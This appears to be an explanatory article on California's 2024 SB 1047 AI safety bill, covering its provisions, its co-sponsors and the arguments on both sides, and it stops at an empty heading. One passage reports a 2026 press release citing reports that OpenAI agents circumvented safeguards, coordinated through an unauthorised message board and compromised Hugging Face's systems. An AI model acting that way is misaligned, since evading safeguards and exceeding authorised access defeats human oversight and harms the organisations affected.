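# The co-sponsors of California's SB 1047 against the technology industry, 2024

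## The bill and the three groups that sponsored it

The California legislature passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to test whether those models could help cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and to guard against it. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill. Three advocacy groups helped him shape it and campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Trade associations, AI companies and venture capital firms opposed it, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the public campaign against it.

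The sides were less clearly divided than Wiener suggested when he likened the debate to a "Jets vs. Sharks" feud (Fortune, 2024). When the bill had its first committee hearings in the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), listed "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" among the supporters.

### Sponsor and author

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group or person who brings a legislator the idea for a bill or helps draft it, then lines up supporters and sends witnesses to hearings. Sponsors have no vote, and when a bill has several, they are called co-sponsors. In Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill, and national reporters often use the word that way, as Fortune did when it wrote that Wiener "sponsored" SB 1047. State documents, such as the Assembly Committee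 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), put Wiener's name beside the bill number and list the three groups as sponsors.

Wiener was interested before the co-sponsors became involved. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a New York Times report that the senator got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists argued about the technology's future. Alexander, who sympathised with the bill, credits the three co-sponsors with much of its detail and support.

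The dates below come from the committee papers, the final bill, and the bill-tracking pages *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (FastDemocracy) and *Bill Texts* (LegiScan).

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee hearing |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee hearing |
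| 19 and 22 August | Last two amended versions |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, with 48 votes in favour |
| 29 August | The Senate approves the Assembly's version |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Published counts for the August votes differ slightly. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, one more vote in favour than the roll call on FastDemocracy. A second release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the last Senate vote as 29–9, which may also be a vote off the final record.

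### What the final bill required

Wiener amended the bill several times, and much of the argument about it concerned earlier versions. The text that went to Newsom is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

The bill's duties fell on developers of a "covered model", meaning one whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing power. The number of operations, or "compute", is a rough proxy for how capable a model is likely to be. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute thresholds every year, but it had no power over the dollar thresholds, which changed only with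 inflation.

The original developer also had duties towards "covered model derivatives", meaning unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. This mattered most for open models, whose developers publish the internal parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download and change. Most people called these models open source in 2024. The drafting on fine-tuned copies is odd, because the definition covers those whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost over $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, and it is unclear whether the drafters meant that.

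"Critical harm" was the bill's term for what developers had to prevent. It covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
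- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to put cybersecurity in place against its theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the model itself and any derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them, which excluded copies on other people's machines. Opponents called the shutdown capability a "kill switch", as did the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff in April.

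The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan of tests and safeguards specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how its tests accounted for later changes by others, and when it would order a shutdown. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the state Attorney General the unredacted version on request.

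The bill's standard throughout was "reasonable care", the test in negligence law of what a careful person would do in the same position. Earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk.

A second set of duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. This was the only outright prohibition on release. The developer made the first judgement about the risk, and no state office had to approve a model in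 advance.

The bill set yearly requirements for developers after they released a model. From 2026, each developer had to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance and publish a redacted copy of the report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance. Developers also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

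The bill's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. Developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. "Employees" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. They could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the model was below the bill's thresholds and the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

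The Attorney General could sue over any violation, whether or not it had caused harm. The heaviest penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could then fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. A developer that never wrote a protocol, but caused no such harm or threat, would have faced a court order and possibly damages and legal costs, but no percentage fine. To judge reasonable care, courts had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The bill gave the public no new right to sue and didn't change existing rights under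 other laws.

The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance, and no one with a financial interest in a company it regulated could have served on it. The board replaced the Frontier Model Division, an office in earlier versions of the bill that would have overseen developers directly. A separate consortium would have designed CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to let people outside the big companies do large-scale AI research. The bill set aside no money for CalCompute, and that section would have taken effect only if a later budget funded it.

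### The three co-sponsors

The Center for AI Safety, the parent of the Action Fund, is a San Francisco research organisation. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, holds a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. The Center is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. SB 1047 came close to turning that concern into legal duties. The Action Fund contributed technical drafting to the bill, whose definitions depend on compute thresholds and on what fine-tuning can do to a model.

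The Action Fund is the Center's lobbying arm. In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, Brandon Gorrell (2024) quoted its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, who became one of the bill's main public defenders. Calvin said the Center set up the fund "partially" because Wiener had made contact, "and we wanted to have a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". On this account, the usual order was reversed: the legislator approached the experts, who then built an organisation that could sponsor his bill.

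Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, as a high school student in California, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. It grew into a network of young activists concerned with biased algorithms, surveillance and deepfakes. Revanur and Sunny Gandhi, who ran its political work, did not accept that campaigners had to choose between harms AI was already doing and worse ones it might do later. Still, sponsoring SB 1047 meant putting effort into a bill that addressed only the possible later harms. Biased bail scores fall far short of its definition of critical harm. Encode Justice gave the bill a constituency of young people, who would live longest with the results, and a sponsor that had started its work on AI with concerns other than extinction.

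AI safety was a newer subject for Economic Security California Action, the state arm of Economic Security Project Action. The parent organisation had campaigned for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power, and Teri Olle, who directed the California group, approached the bill with those concerns. CalCompute was the obvious attraction, since a company that owns scarce computing power can decide who gets to do research with it. Earlier versions of the bill had done more to limit that kind of control. The June text still required developers who sold access to a covered model to publish uniform prices and barred unlawful discrimination between customers, but those clauses had been removed by August.

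Olle's other concern was who gets to set safety standards. In 2024 the companies largely set their own, through voluntary commitments. The Assembly committee's staff shared the concern and opened their analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that those companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The bill partly addressed this. Each developer would still write its own protocol, but an auditor would check it and the Attorney General could sue the company over it.

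### Effective altruism, and a stake in a start-up

Opponents said the bill was the project of a small, well-funded movement. In July 2024, Sanjana Friedman's *California's Controversial AI Bill* described the Center for AI Safety as closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort and has long treated AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Friedman put the Center's grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million and called that foundation the movement's "philanthropy arm".

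The ties were real, though "arm" overstates them. Open Philanthropy was a separate grantmaker that published its grants and got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The charge also fits one co-sponsor much better than the other two, which started out working on bail algorithms and guaranteed income. The ties do help explain why the bill addressed catastrophic risk rather than everyday harms.

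The more specific accusation was that Hendrycks stood to profit from a law his own organisation had helped to write. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI systems and launched publicly in mid-July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Within days, Gorrell argued that its products "seem positioned to provide the type of auditing data the bill would require". Pirate Wires (2024), which published Gorrell's article, dates it 19 July, which fits the launch, although one copy carries a June date.

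Gray Swan (2024) answered on 25 July that it held no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and that its business did not depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Hendrycks said the same on X, as Fortune later reported. He had a similar arrangement with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which he had advised since 2023 for a one-dollar salary and no equity, according to SCAI's contributor profile *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

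Gray Swan had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and an AI safety law might have brought it customers even if it never audited anybody. The complaint therefore had some merit while Hendrycks held his stake, which he gave up within a week of the article. There is less reason to suspect that the audit rule was meant to benefit Gray Swan. The March version of the bill required audits only "as appropriate", although it did provide for the accreditation of outside certifiers. Mandatory third-party audits arrived in June, on the Assembly privacy committee's list of its own amendments. The co-sponsors may have asked the committee for them, but the bill required developers to hire an independent auditor, not to buy testing tools.

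## The policy arguments: timing, federal law, liability and open models

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Eight days later she and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. On 19 August she and one of the seven, Anna Eshoo, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly about the version Wiener had just amended. Lofgren did support CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. Her letters set out with some care several objections that companies and investors made more loudly. Gandhi replied to the eight Democrats for Encode Justice the following week in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter on the bill's campaign site, SafeSecureAI.

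Part of the dispute was over what the bill required, but much of it would have remained even if everyone had read the text the same way.

### Whether the tests were good enough

"The science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy," Lofgren wrote. Developers would have to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm, and she argued that no standard test could reliably tell them. Liability that depended on such tests would therefore rest on guidance that did not exist. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that researchers disagreed about the field's basic definitions. They cited a report of new abilities emerging in large language models, which they said a later statistical analysis had "debunked". If specialists could misjudge models that badly, a legislature had reason to hesitate before giving their judgements legal force. In its own letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that auditors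 would have no common benchmarks.

Gandhi replied that society should not wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it. The bill required developers only to take reasonable care, and many of the leading companies had already promised the White House that they would do this kind of testing. He also wrote that the eight Democrats were wrong to claim that developers would have to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and that no such guidance existed yet. According to Gandhi, the bill contained no such requirement, and NIST had published detailed guidance in July 2024.

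He was right about the requirement, at least for the August text. It required developers only to consider guidance from NIST and similar bodies, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned paper favourable to the bill. His other point was weaker, because NIST had issued its July document on the misuse of foundation models as a draft for comment.

The standard of reasonable care largely answers Lofgren's objection, because what counts as reasonable changes as testing improves, and a court is unlikely to fault a developer for not running a test that doesn't exist yet. Companies that had promised the White House they would test their models also couldn't easily argue that testing was impossible. But promising to run tests is a smaller commitment than letting a court decide, after a disaster, whether they were good enough. A developer could have tested diligently and still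 missed a danger, and nobody in 2024 could have told it in advance how much testing would count as reasonable care. Gandhi expected the legal duty itself to push companies to improve their tests. That was plausible but uncertain, and Lofgren wanted further study first.

### Catastrophe and everyday harm

The eight Democrats also complained that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Lofgren listed misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs as neglected harms. She saw "ample evidence" for misinformation and discrimination, but very little for mass casualties caused by advanced models. The computer scientist and investor Andrew Ng similarly told reporters for KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is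 Up for a Vote* that regulating hypothetical risks of the technology, instead of concrete risks of its applications, would not make AI safer.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that, even if the danger was real, a California rule on models would not help much. A developer in another state could publish a modified version of a model that California had restricted, and anyone in Los Angeles could download it. Because someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon needs physical tools as well as instructions, they preferred federal controls on the tools.

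Gandhi called the choice between present and future harms a false one and asked for a "both/and" approach. He conceded that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, agreed that these needed separate laws, and pointed to Encode Justice's work on them. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, some of them on deepfakes, according to Roll Call, which supports Gandhi's view that the state could address both kinds of harm. In his letter, Gandhi did not respond to the argument about physical tools.

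The other co-sponsors disputed the word "existential". Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding a machine takeover plausible. He had in mind hackers or foreign states using AI to take down infrastructure or design biological weapons. Revanur and Olle, like Wiener, told Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that they were far more focused on catastrophe than on extinction.

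The bill's text supports them, since a cyberattack that cost $500 million and killed nobody would have counted as a critical harm. Still, the bill's own side had raised the risk of extinction. The Action Fund's parent had become known for a statement about it. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who favoured the bill, described it as a way to oversee AI that might escape human control, "potentially resulting in human extinction".

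The bill's supporters gave different accounts at different times of how close the catastrophes were. In May, Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that even the most powerful models of the day lacked the hazardous capabilities he was worried about, and that the next generation "probably won't" have them either. Three months later, Gandhi told the House Democrats that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". As evidence, he said that AI systems had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills. Rudimentary hacking falls far short of a $500 million attack on a power grid. But in the co-sponsors' joint release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Gandhi wrote only that AI systems "may soon" cause critical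 harms.

The case for SB 1047 in 2024 rested on predicted harm, and Lofgren was entitled to say so. But her demand for evidence of actual harm is hard to meet, because the first such evidence would be a disaster.

Later reports support the forecast about hacking more than they support her doubts. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a 2026 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, cited reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had circumvented safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in at one company falls well short of an attack on critical infrastructure, and it has no bearing on biological weapons.

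### Sacramento or Washington

OpenAI took no public position on the bill for months. On 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose it. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing powerful models safely but wanted federal agencies to pursue it. Kwon argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that the expertise is in bodies such as NIST, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. He said that if states competed with these bodies for the few people who understand the subject, both state and federal oversight would get worse. He also argued that decisions about open and closed models involve export controls and investment rules, which only the federal government can set. OpenAI saw a role for states in narrower matters, such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and the building of data centres.

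Lofgren and Eshoo reached the same conclusion, although they had fought in Congress to protect California's privacy laws and its clean-air exemption from federal override. They wrote that AI was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries.

Gandhi replied to the members of Congress that Congress had not done its job. He said it had passed no comprehensive law on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality, and that the TikTok ban was the only exception. If the eight Democrats thought a state rule inappropriate, they could write a federal one, which could preempt, or override, California's. Olle told Lovely that the issue was who decides. In her view, company insiders few enough to "fit in a minivan" were then setting the safety standards for AI.

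In his response to OpenAI, Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He also said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", which was close to the truth. Kwon named the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state running them and did not criticise the protocols' contents.

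Two former OpenAI employees, who belonged to none of the co-sponsoring groups, went further than Wiener. They had resigned because they "lost trust" that the company would develop its systems safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that the federal measures OpenAI praised neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's own descriptions of those measures support this criticism. It had endorsed three bills in Congress: one to establish the new US AI Safety Institute in law, one to widen access to research computing and one on AI education. None of these, as OpenAI described them, would have set requirements for developers to meet before releasing a model.

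Saunders and Kokotajlo also doubted OpenAI's good faith, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation. They contrasted the company with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes to SB 1047 and then concluded that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

Later events supported those who were sceptical of federal action on AI. In the summer of 2024 Wiener warned that the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, as reported in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

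But the failures of Congress don't show that California could have regulated AI well. Neither Gandhi nor Wiener said much about where a state agency would find specialists in weapons risk, although the bill reserved one board seat for a weapons expert. Federal preemption was also a less reliable safeguard than Gandhi suggested, because a Congress too gridlocked to pass a good AI law might also have been too gridlocked to displace a bad one from California.

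### Developers, users and the law of negligence

Investors objected more fundamentally to making model developers liable at all, an objection that would have applied to a federal bill as well. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at a16z, said, "There should be zero liability at the model layer." He regarded models as neutral tools, like databases, and wanted the law to target the people who misuse them. He compared holding a developer responsible for what others did with a modified model to holding a car manufacturer responsible for a crash in a car that the driver had altered. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) likewise argued that the bill's basic fault was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse, and that no amendment could fix this.

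Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, made the legal argument against the bill. Technology companies in America have generally been free to research and publish, with regulation starting when a product reaches consumers. Even strict product liability, which makes a company pay for defects whether or not it was careless, covers only products the company sells or distributes. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, on a model that might never be released. Federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

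Gandhi's general argument against laws that apply only after misuse drew on the example of social media. He wrote to the House Democrats that young people had watched governments act too late on it and wanted action before the harm "this time". Midha's rule works tolerably well for ordinary misuse, because the police can find a fraudster and a court can compensate the victims. It works badly for mass casualties, because no punishment or payment afterwards is adequate and an attacker may not care about prison. The developer is also the only party able to test a model before anyone else has it. The car analogy still has some force, though, because a developer can foresee some misuse of a general-purpose system but surely not all of it.

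The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener argued in his May letter that California's Civil Code already required developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. Anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue for compensation under tort law. He admitted that courts had barely begun to work out how this law applied to AI, and presented SB 1047 as clarifying it. He said he had rejected proposals to let members of the public sue under the bill and to make developers automatically liable for damage.

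a16z replied that existing exposure was much narrower than this. A contract governs most use of software, and where there is a contract, California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. To that limited exposure the bill would add audits, written protocols, heavy fines, and court orders to shut a model down or delete it.

The point about contracts is correct but doesn't apply to most of what the bill covered. The rule Ramaswamy cited protects a company from lawsuits by customers who have lost money. It would not stop the family of someone killed in an attack from suing, because they never signed a contract and their loss isn't merely financial. It would matter more after a cyberattack that emptied accounts but caused no physical damage.

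a16z had the stronger argument on the larger question of whether SB 1047 created new liability. Tort law already lets victims claim compensation after they are harmed. SB 1047 would have added to those remedies by letting the state sue over a breach of duty. The August amendments narrowed the fines, which reduced the new liability but did not remove it.

Gandhi did not play down the bill's liability provisions. He told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that companies were frightened because they would have to meet the standards that nearly every other American product meets. Olle similarly told Lovely that the industry was "allergic to regulation because they've never been meaningfully regulated". This view is hard to reconcile with Wiener's, because the bill would not have frightened developers much if they already faced the same duty in every courtroom. Both views could be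 right if the duty existed on paper and nobody had yet enforced it, but then SB 1047 would have changed a good deal in practice, and Gandhi was defending that change while Wiener was telling developers they had little to fear from it.

### Who answers for an open model

Developers who publish their models had the most cause to worry. Meta's Llama models had passed 300 million downloads, and in June 2024 the company told Wiener that the bill would discourage such releases. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can change them without the developer's knowledge. Meta argued that companies would stop publishing models if they might be held responsible for all those changes, The Markup reported. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the same concern, even about developers that had tested their models properly. He told Roll Call that the bill made a model's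 creator "responsible for the impacts on the whole chain of innovation". Mozilla said it favoured regulating AI, so its objection is harder to attribute to a general dislike of rules.

Small companies were part of this argument because many built their products on models that larger firms gave away, though few could ever spend $100 million on training. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill would devastate the open-source community, mainly because of its shutdown rule. She wanted California to encourage open development instead, according to a summary by CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill. Lovely pointed out that a16z had recently invested in Li's start-up, which her article did not mention.

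Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. The bill never became law, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway, so his prediction is weak evidence against the bill.

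Gandhi rejected the claim that SB 1047 would slow open-source work. He cited CalCompute, the limits on the shutdown requirement, and the rule that passed responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model. In his May letter, Wiener had promised that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements, and that the duties would apply only to developers who trained an open model more powerful than any then in existence.

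The $10 million rule, which Wiener added to reassure start-ups, did more for people who use open models than for the company that publishes them. It moved responsibility away from the publisher only for expensive modifications, and cheap ones can be just as dangerous. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which took the bill's side on most points, noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer's tests had to allow for such changes. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* objected that developers would have to take reasonable care over fine-tuned versions made by other people. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* went further, arguing that the required protections against misuse and modification were "fundamentally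 incompatible" with sharing a model openly.

The bill asked for reasonable care, which for a model without dangerous capabilities would have meant little beyond testing and paperwork. But a model that anyone can alter for a few dollars cannot be reliably safeguarded. Brookings conceded that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restriction, and that the bill made open release harder to that extent. It added that the bill mattered only where existing tort law did not already impose a similar standard. Hardly any court had applied that law to AI, so nobody could say how much the bill would add.

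Reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private for a model that could materially help someone build a weapon. Gandhi did not address that case in his reply. Lofgren acknowledged that the dangers of open release might one day justify such a precaution, but thought the evidence in 2024 was against it. She cited a July report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

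## Disputed statements about what the bill required

Other disputes concerned what SB 1047 required. A reader could settle many of them by checking the right version of Wiener's bill, which changed on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July 2024, and twice more in August. Critics sometimes attacked wording that Wiener had already removed. He also sometimes defended wording that wasn't in the bill.

The main exchange began with Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains very young companies. The Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that the firm wrote in June to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. About 140 AI start-ups also signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Wiener answered Y Combinator and a16z together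 on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), published on the bill's campaign site. Ramaswamy replied for a16z on 2 August, working from the bill's 3 July text.

### Prison for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The warning was based on the yearly compliance statement, which the July text required a senior officer to certify under penalty of perjury. The statement had to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and the risk that the developer's protocol would fail to prevent them.

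Y Combinator's statement was false. As Brookings explained, perjury in California requires a defendant to have wilfully stated that something was true while knowing that it was false. An executive who honestly certified a model's risks and turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. Wiener made the same point about good-faith mistakes and failed predictions. The version of the bill in print until 20 June also protected a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, if it reported the error and stopped running the model until it complied.

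Ramaswamy made a narrower argument. He accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but wrote that the legal test was wilfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. His main objection was that officers would have to swear to the likely size of a disaster that has never happened, which is harder than swearing that an audit took place. He thought officers would fear prosecution for leaving out some remote danger, so their lawyers would tell them to list everything, and the state would learn very little from the certificate.

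The fear of prosecution was still exaggerated, because leaving out a risk that a developer honestly considers negligible isn't a knowing lie. The prediction about defensive paperwork is more convincing, although it applies almost as well to statements not made under penalty of perjury. Ramaswamy also got the timing wrong. He complained that developers would swear to risks before releasing their products, but the July text set the first deadline 30 days after release.

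Opponents could fairly say that the bill carried some criminal liability, which Wiener acknowledged for people who "intentionally lie to the government". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) was more accurate than Y Combinator in warning of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities", though it didn't mention that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. Its August letter also described the fines as based on the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, but by 3 July the bill based them on the cost of computing power alone.

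Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* then stated that the bill had no criminal penalties and that the only earlier one had been for intentional lying. Brookings thought the change might matter little, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and developers would still face civil liability for lying to the state.

### Proof that a model was safe

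R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Other critics wrote that developers would have to "prove" or "certify" this, and researchers at Caltech called the task virtually impossible.

R Street's "guarantee" was wrong about both the standard and the consequence of missing it. The first version of the bill came closest to that standard. It exempted developers from most duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that their model had a hazardous capability. In the spring the California Legislature changed the test to "provide reasonable assurance", and the bill came to define that phrase as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". This limited duty exemption was also optional, so a developer that couldn't give the assurance could still train its model if it followed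 the safety rules.

CalChamber's better objection to the exemption was that developers had to decide whether a model qualified before they trained it, when they had nothing to test. The Assembly privacy committee's staff agreed that this was confusing, and the committee removed the exemption in June. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to have a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk and specified which test results would be good enough.

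Ramaswamy was right to complain that the definition explained only what reasonable assurance was not. A court would have known little more than that the standard was lower than certainty. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had told the committee that the bill put "sensible guardrails" around serious risks, but that phrase didn't help a developer work out how sure it had to be.

In August, Wiener responded to a false claim about proof by weakening the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The new standard concerned a developer's conduct rather than its confidence in the result. A company might test a model diligently and still be unable to give much assurance about it. Brookings expected the change to make the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

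### Start-ups and the cost of fine-tuning

Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that the bill did not apply to start-ups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Encode Justice had written to the privacy committee that models of this size did not yet publicly exist. Ramaswamy replied that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

He was right about the wording. In June and July, the bill's $100 million minimum cost applied only to models trained from scratch. The bill covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. In his letter, Wiener mentioned fine-tuning with "massive amounts of compute" as a second way to come under the bill, but he left it out when he described who was exempt.

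How much this mattered depends on the price of computing. Encode Justice put the cost of a model trained with 10^26 operations at $100 million or more. Taking $100 million as a round figure, the cost of reaching the fine-tuning threshold was:

(3 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26) × $100 million = $30 million

Few start-ups could spend $30 million on a single fine-tuning run in 2024, but computing gets cheaper. At a tenth of the price, the same run would have cost $3 million, and the bill's $100 million minimum applied only to models trained from scratch. Wiener addressed this in August by adding a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. It would have exempted nobody at 2024 prices, but would have begun to exempt developers once computing cost a third as much.

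Ramaswamy then wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a covered model derivative had no lower limit. The safety duties fell on developers, and the bill defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. The law firm Orrick (2024) read the definition the same way in July. If a start-up had spent $50,000 adapting a downloaded model, it would have created a derivative, and the original developer would have been responsible for it. Brookings corrected a16z on this point but was wrong to treat the remark about fine-tuning costs as a misrepresentation, because the remark was accurate under the July text.

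Ramaswamy also miscounted the affected models. He listed Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4 as already above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. These companies had trained their models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it.

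He also pointed out that several start-ups in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Some might eventually have come under the bill, but its threshold was based on the computing for one model, not on how much money a company had raised. Ramaswamy also worried that from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could change the compute thresholds with no guardrails. The privacy committee's staff considered the division's discretion "considerably constrained", because it had to follow the scientific literature and recognised standards and could not change the $100 million minimum. However, the July text set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning.

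Y Combinator's more exaggerated claim was that courts might apply the bill to "pedestrian software" or Google's search algorithm. The bill defined artificial intelligence loosely, but its precise cost and compute thresholds excluded ordinary software.

### The shutdown rule and open models

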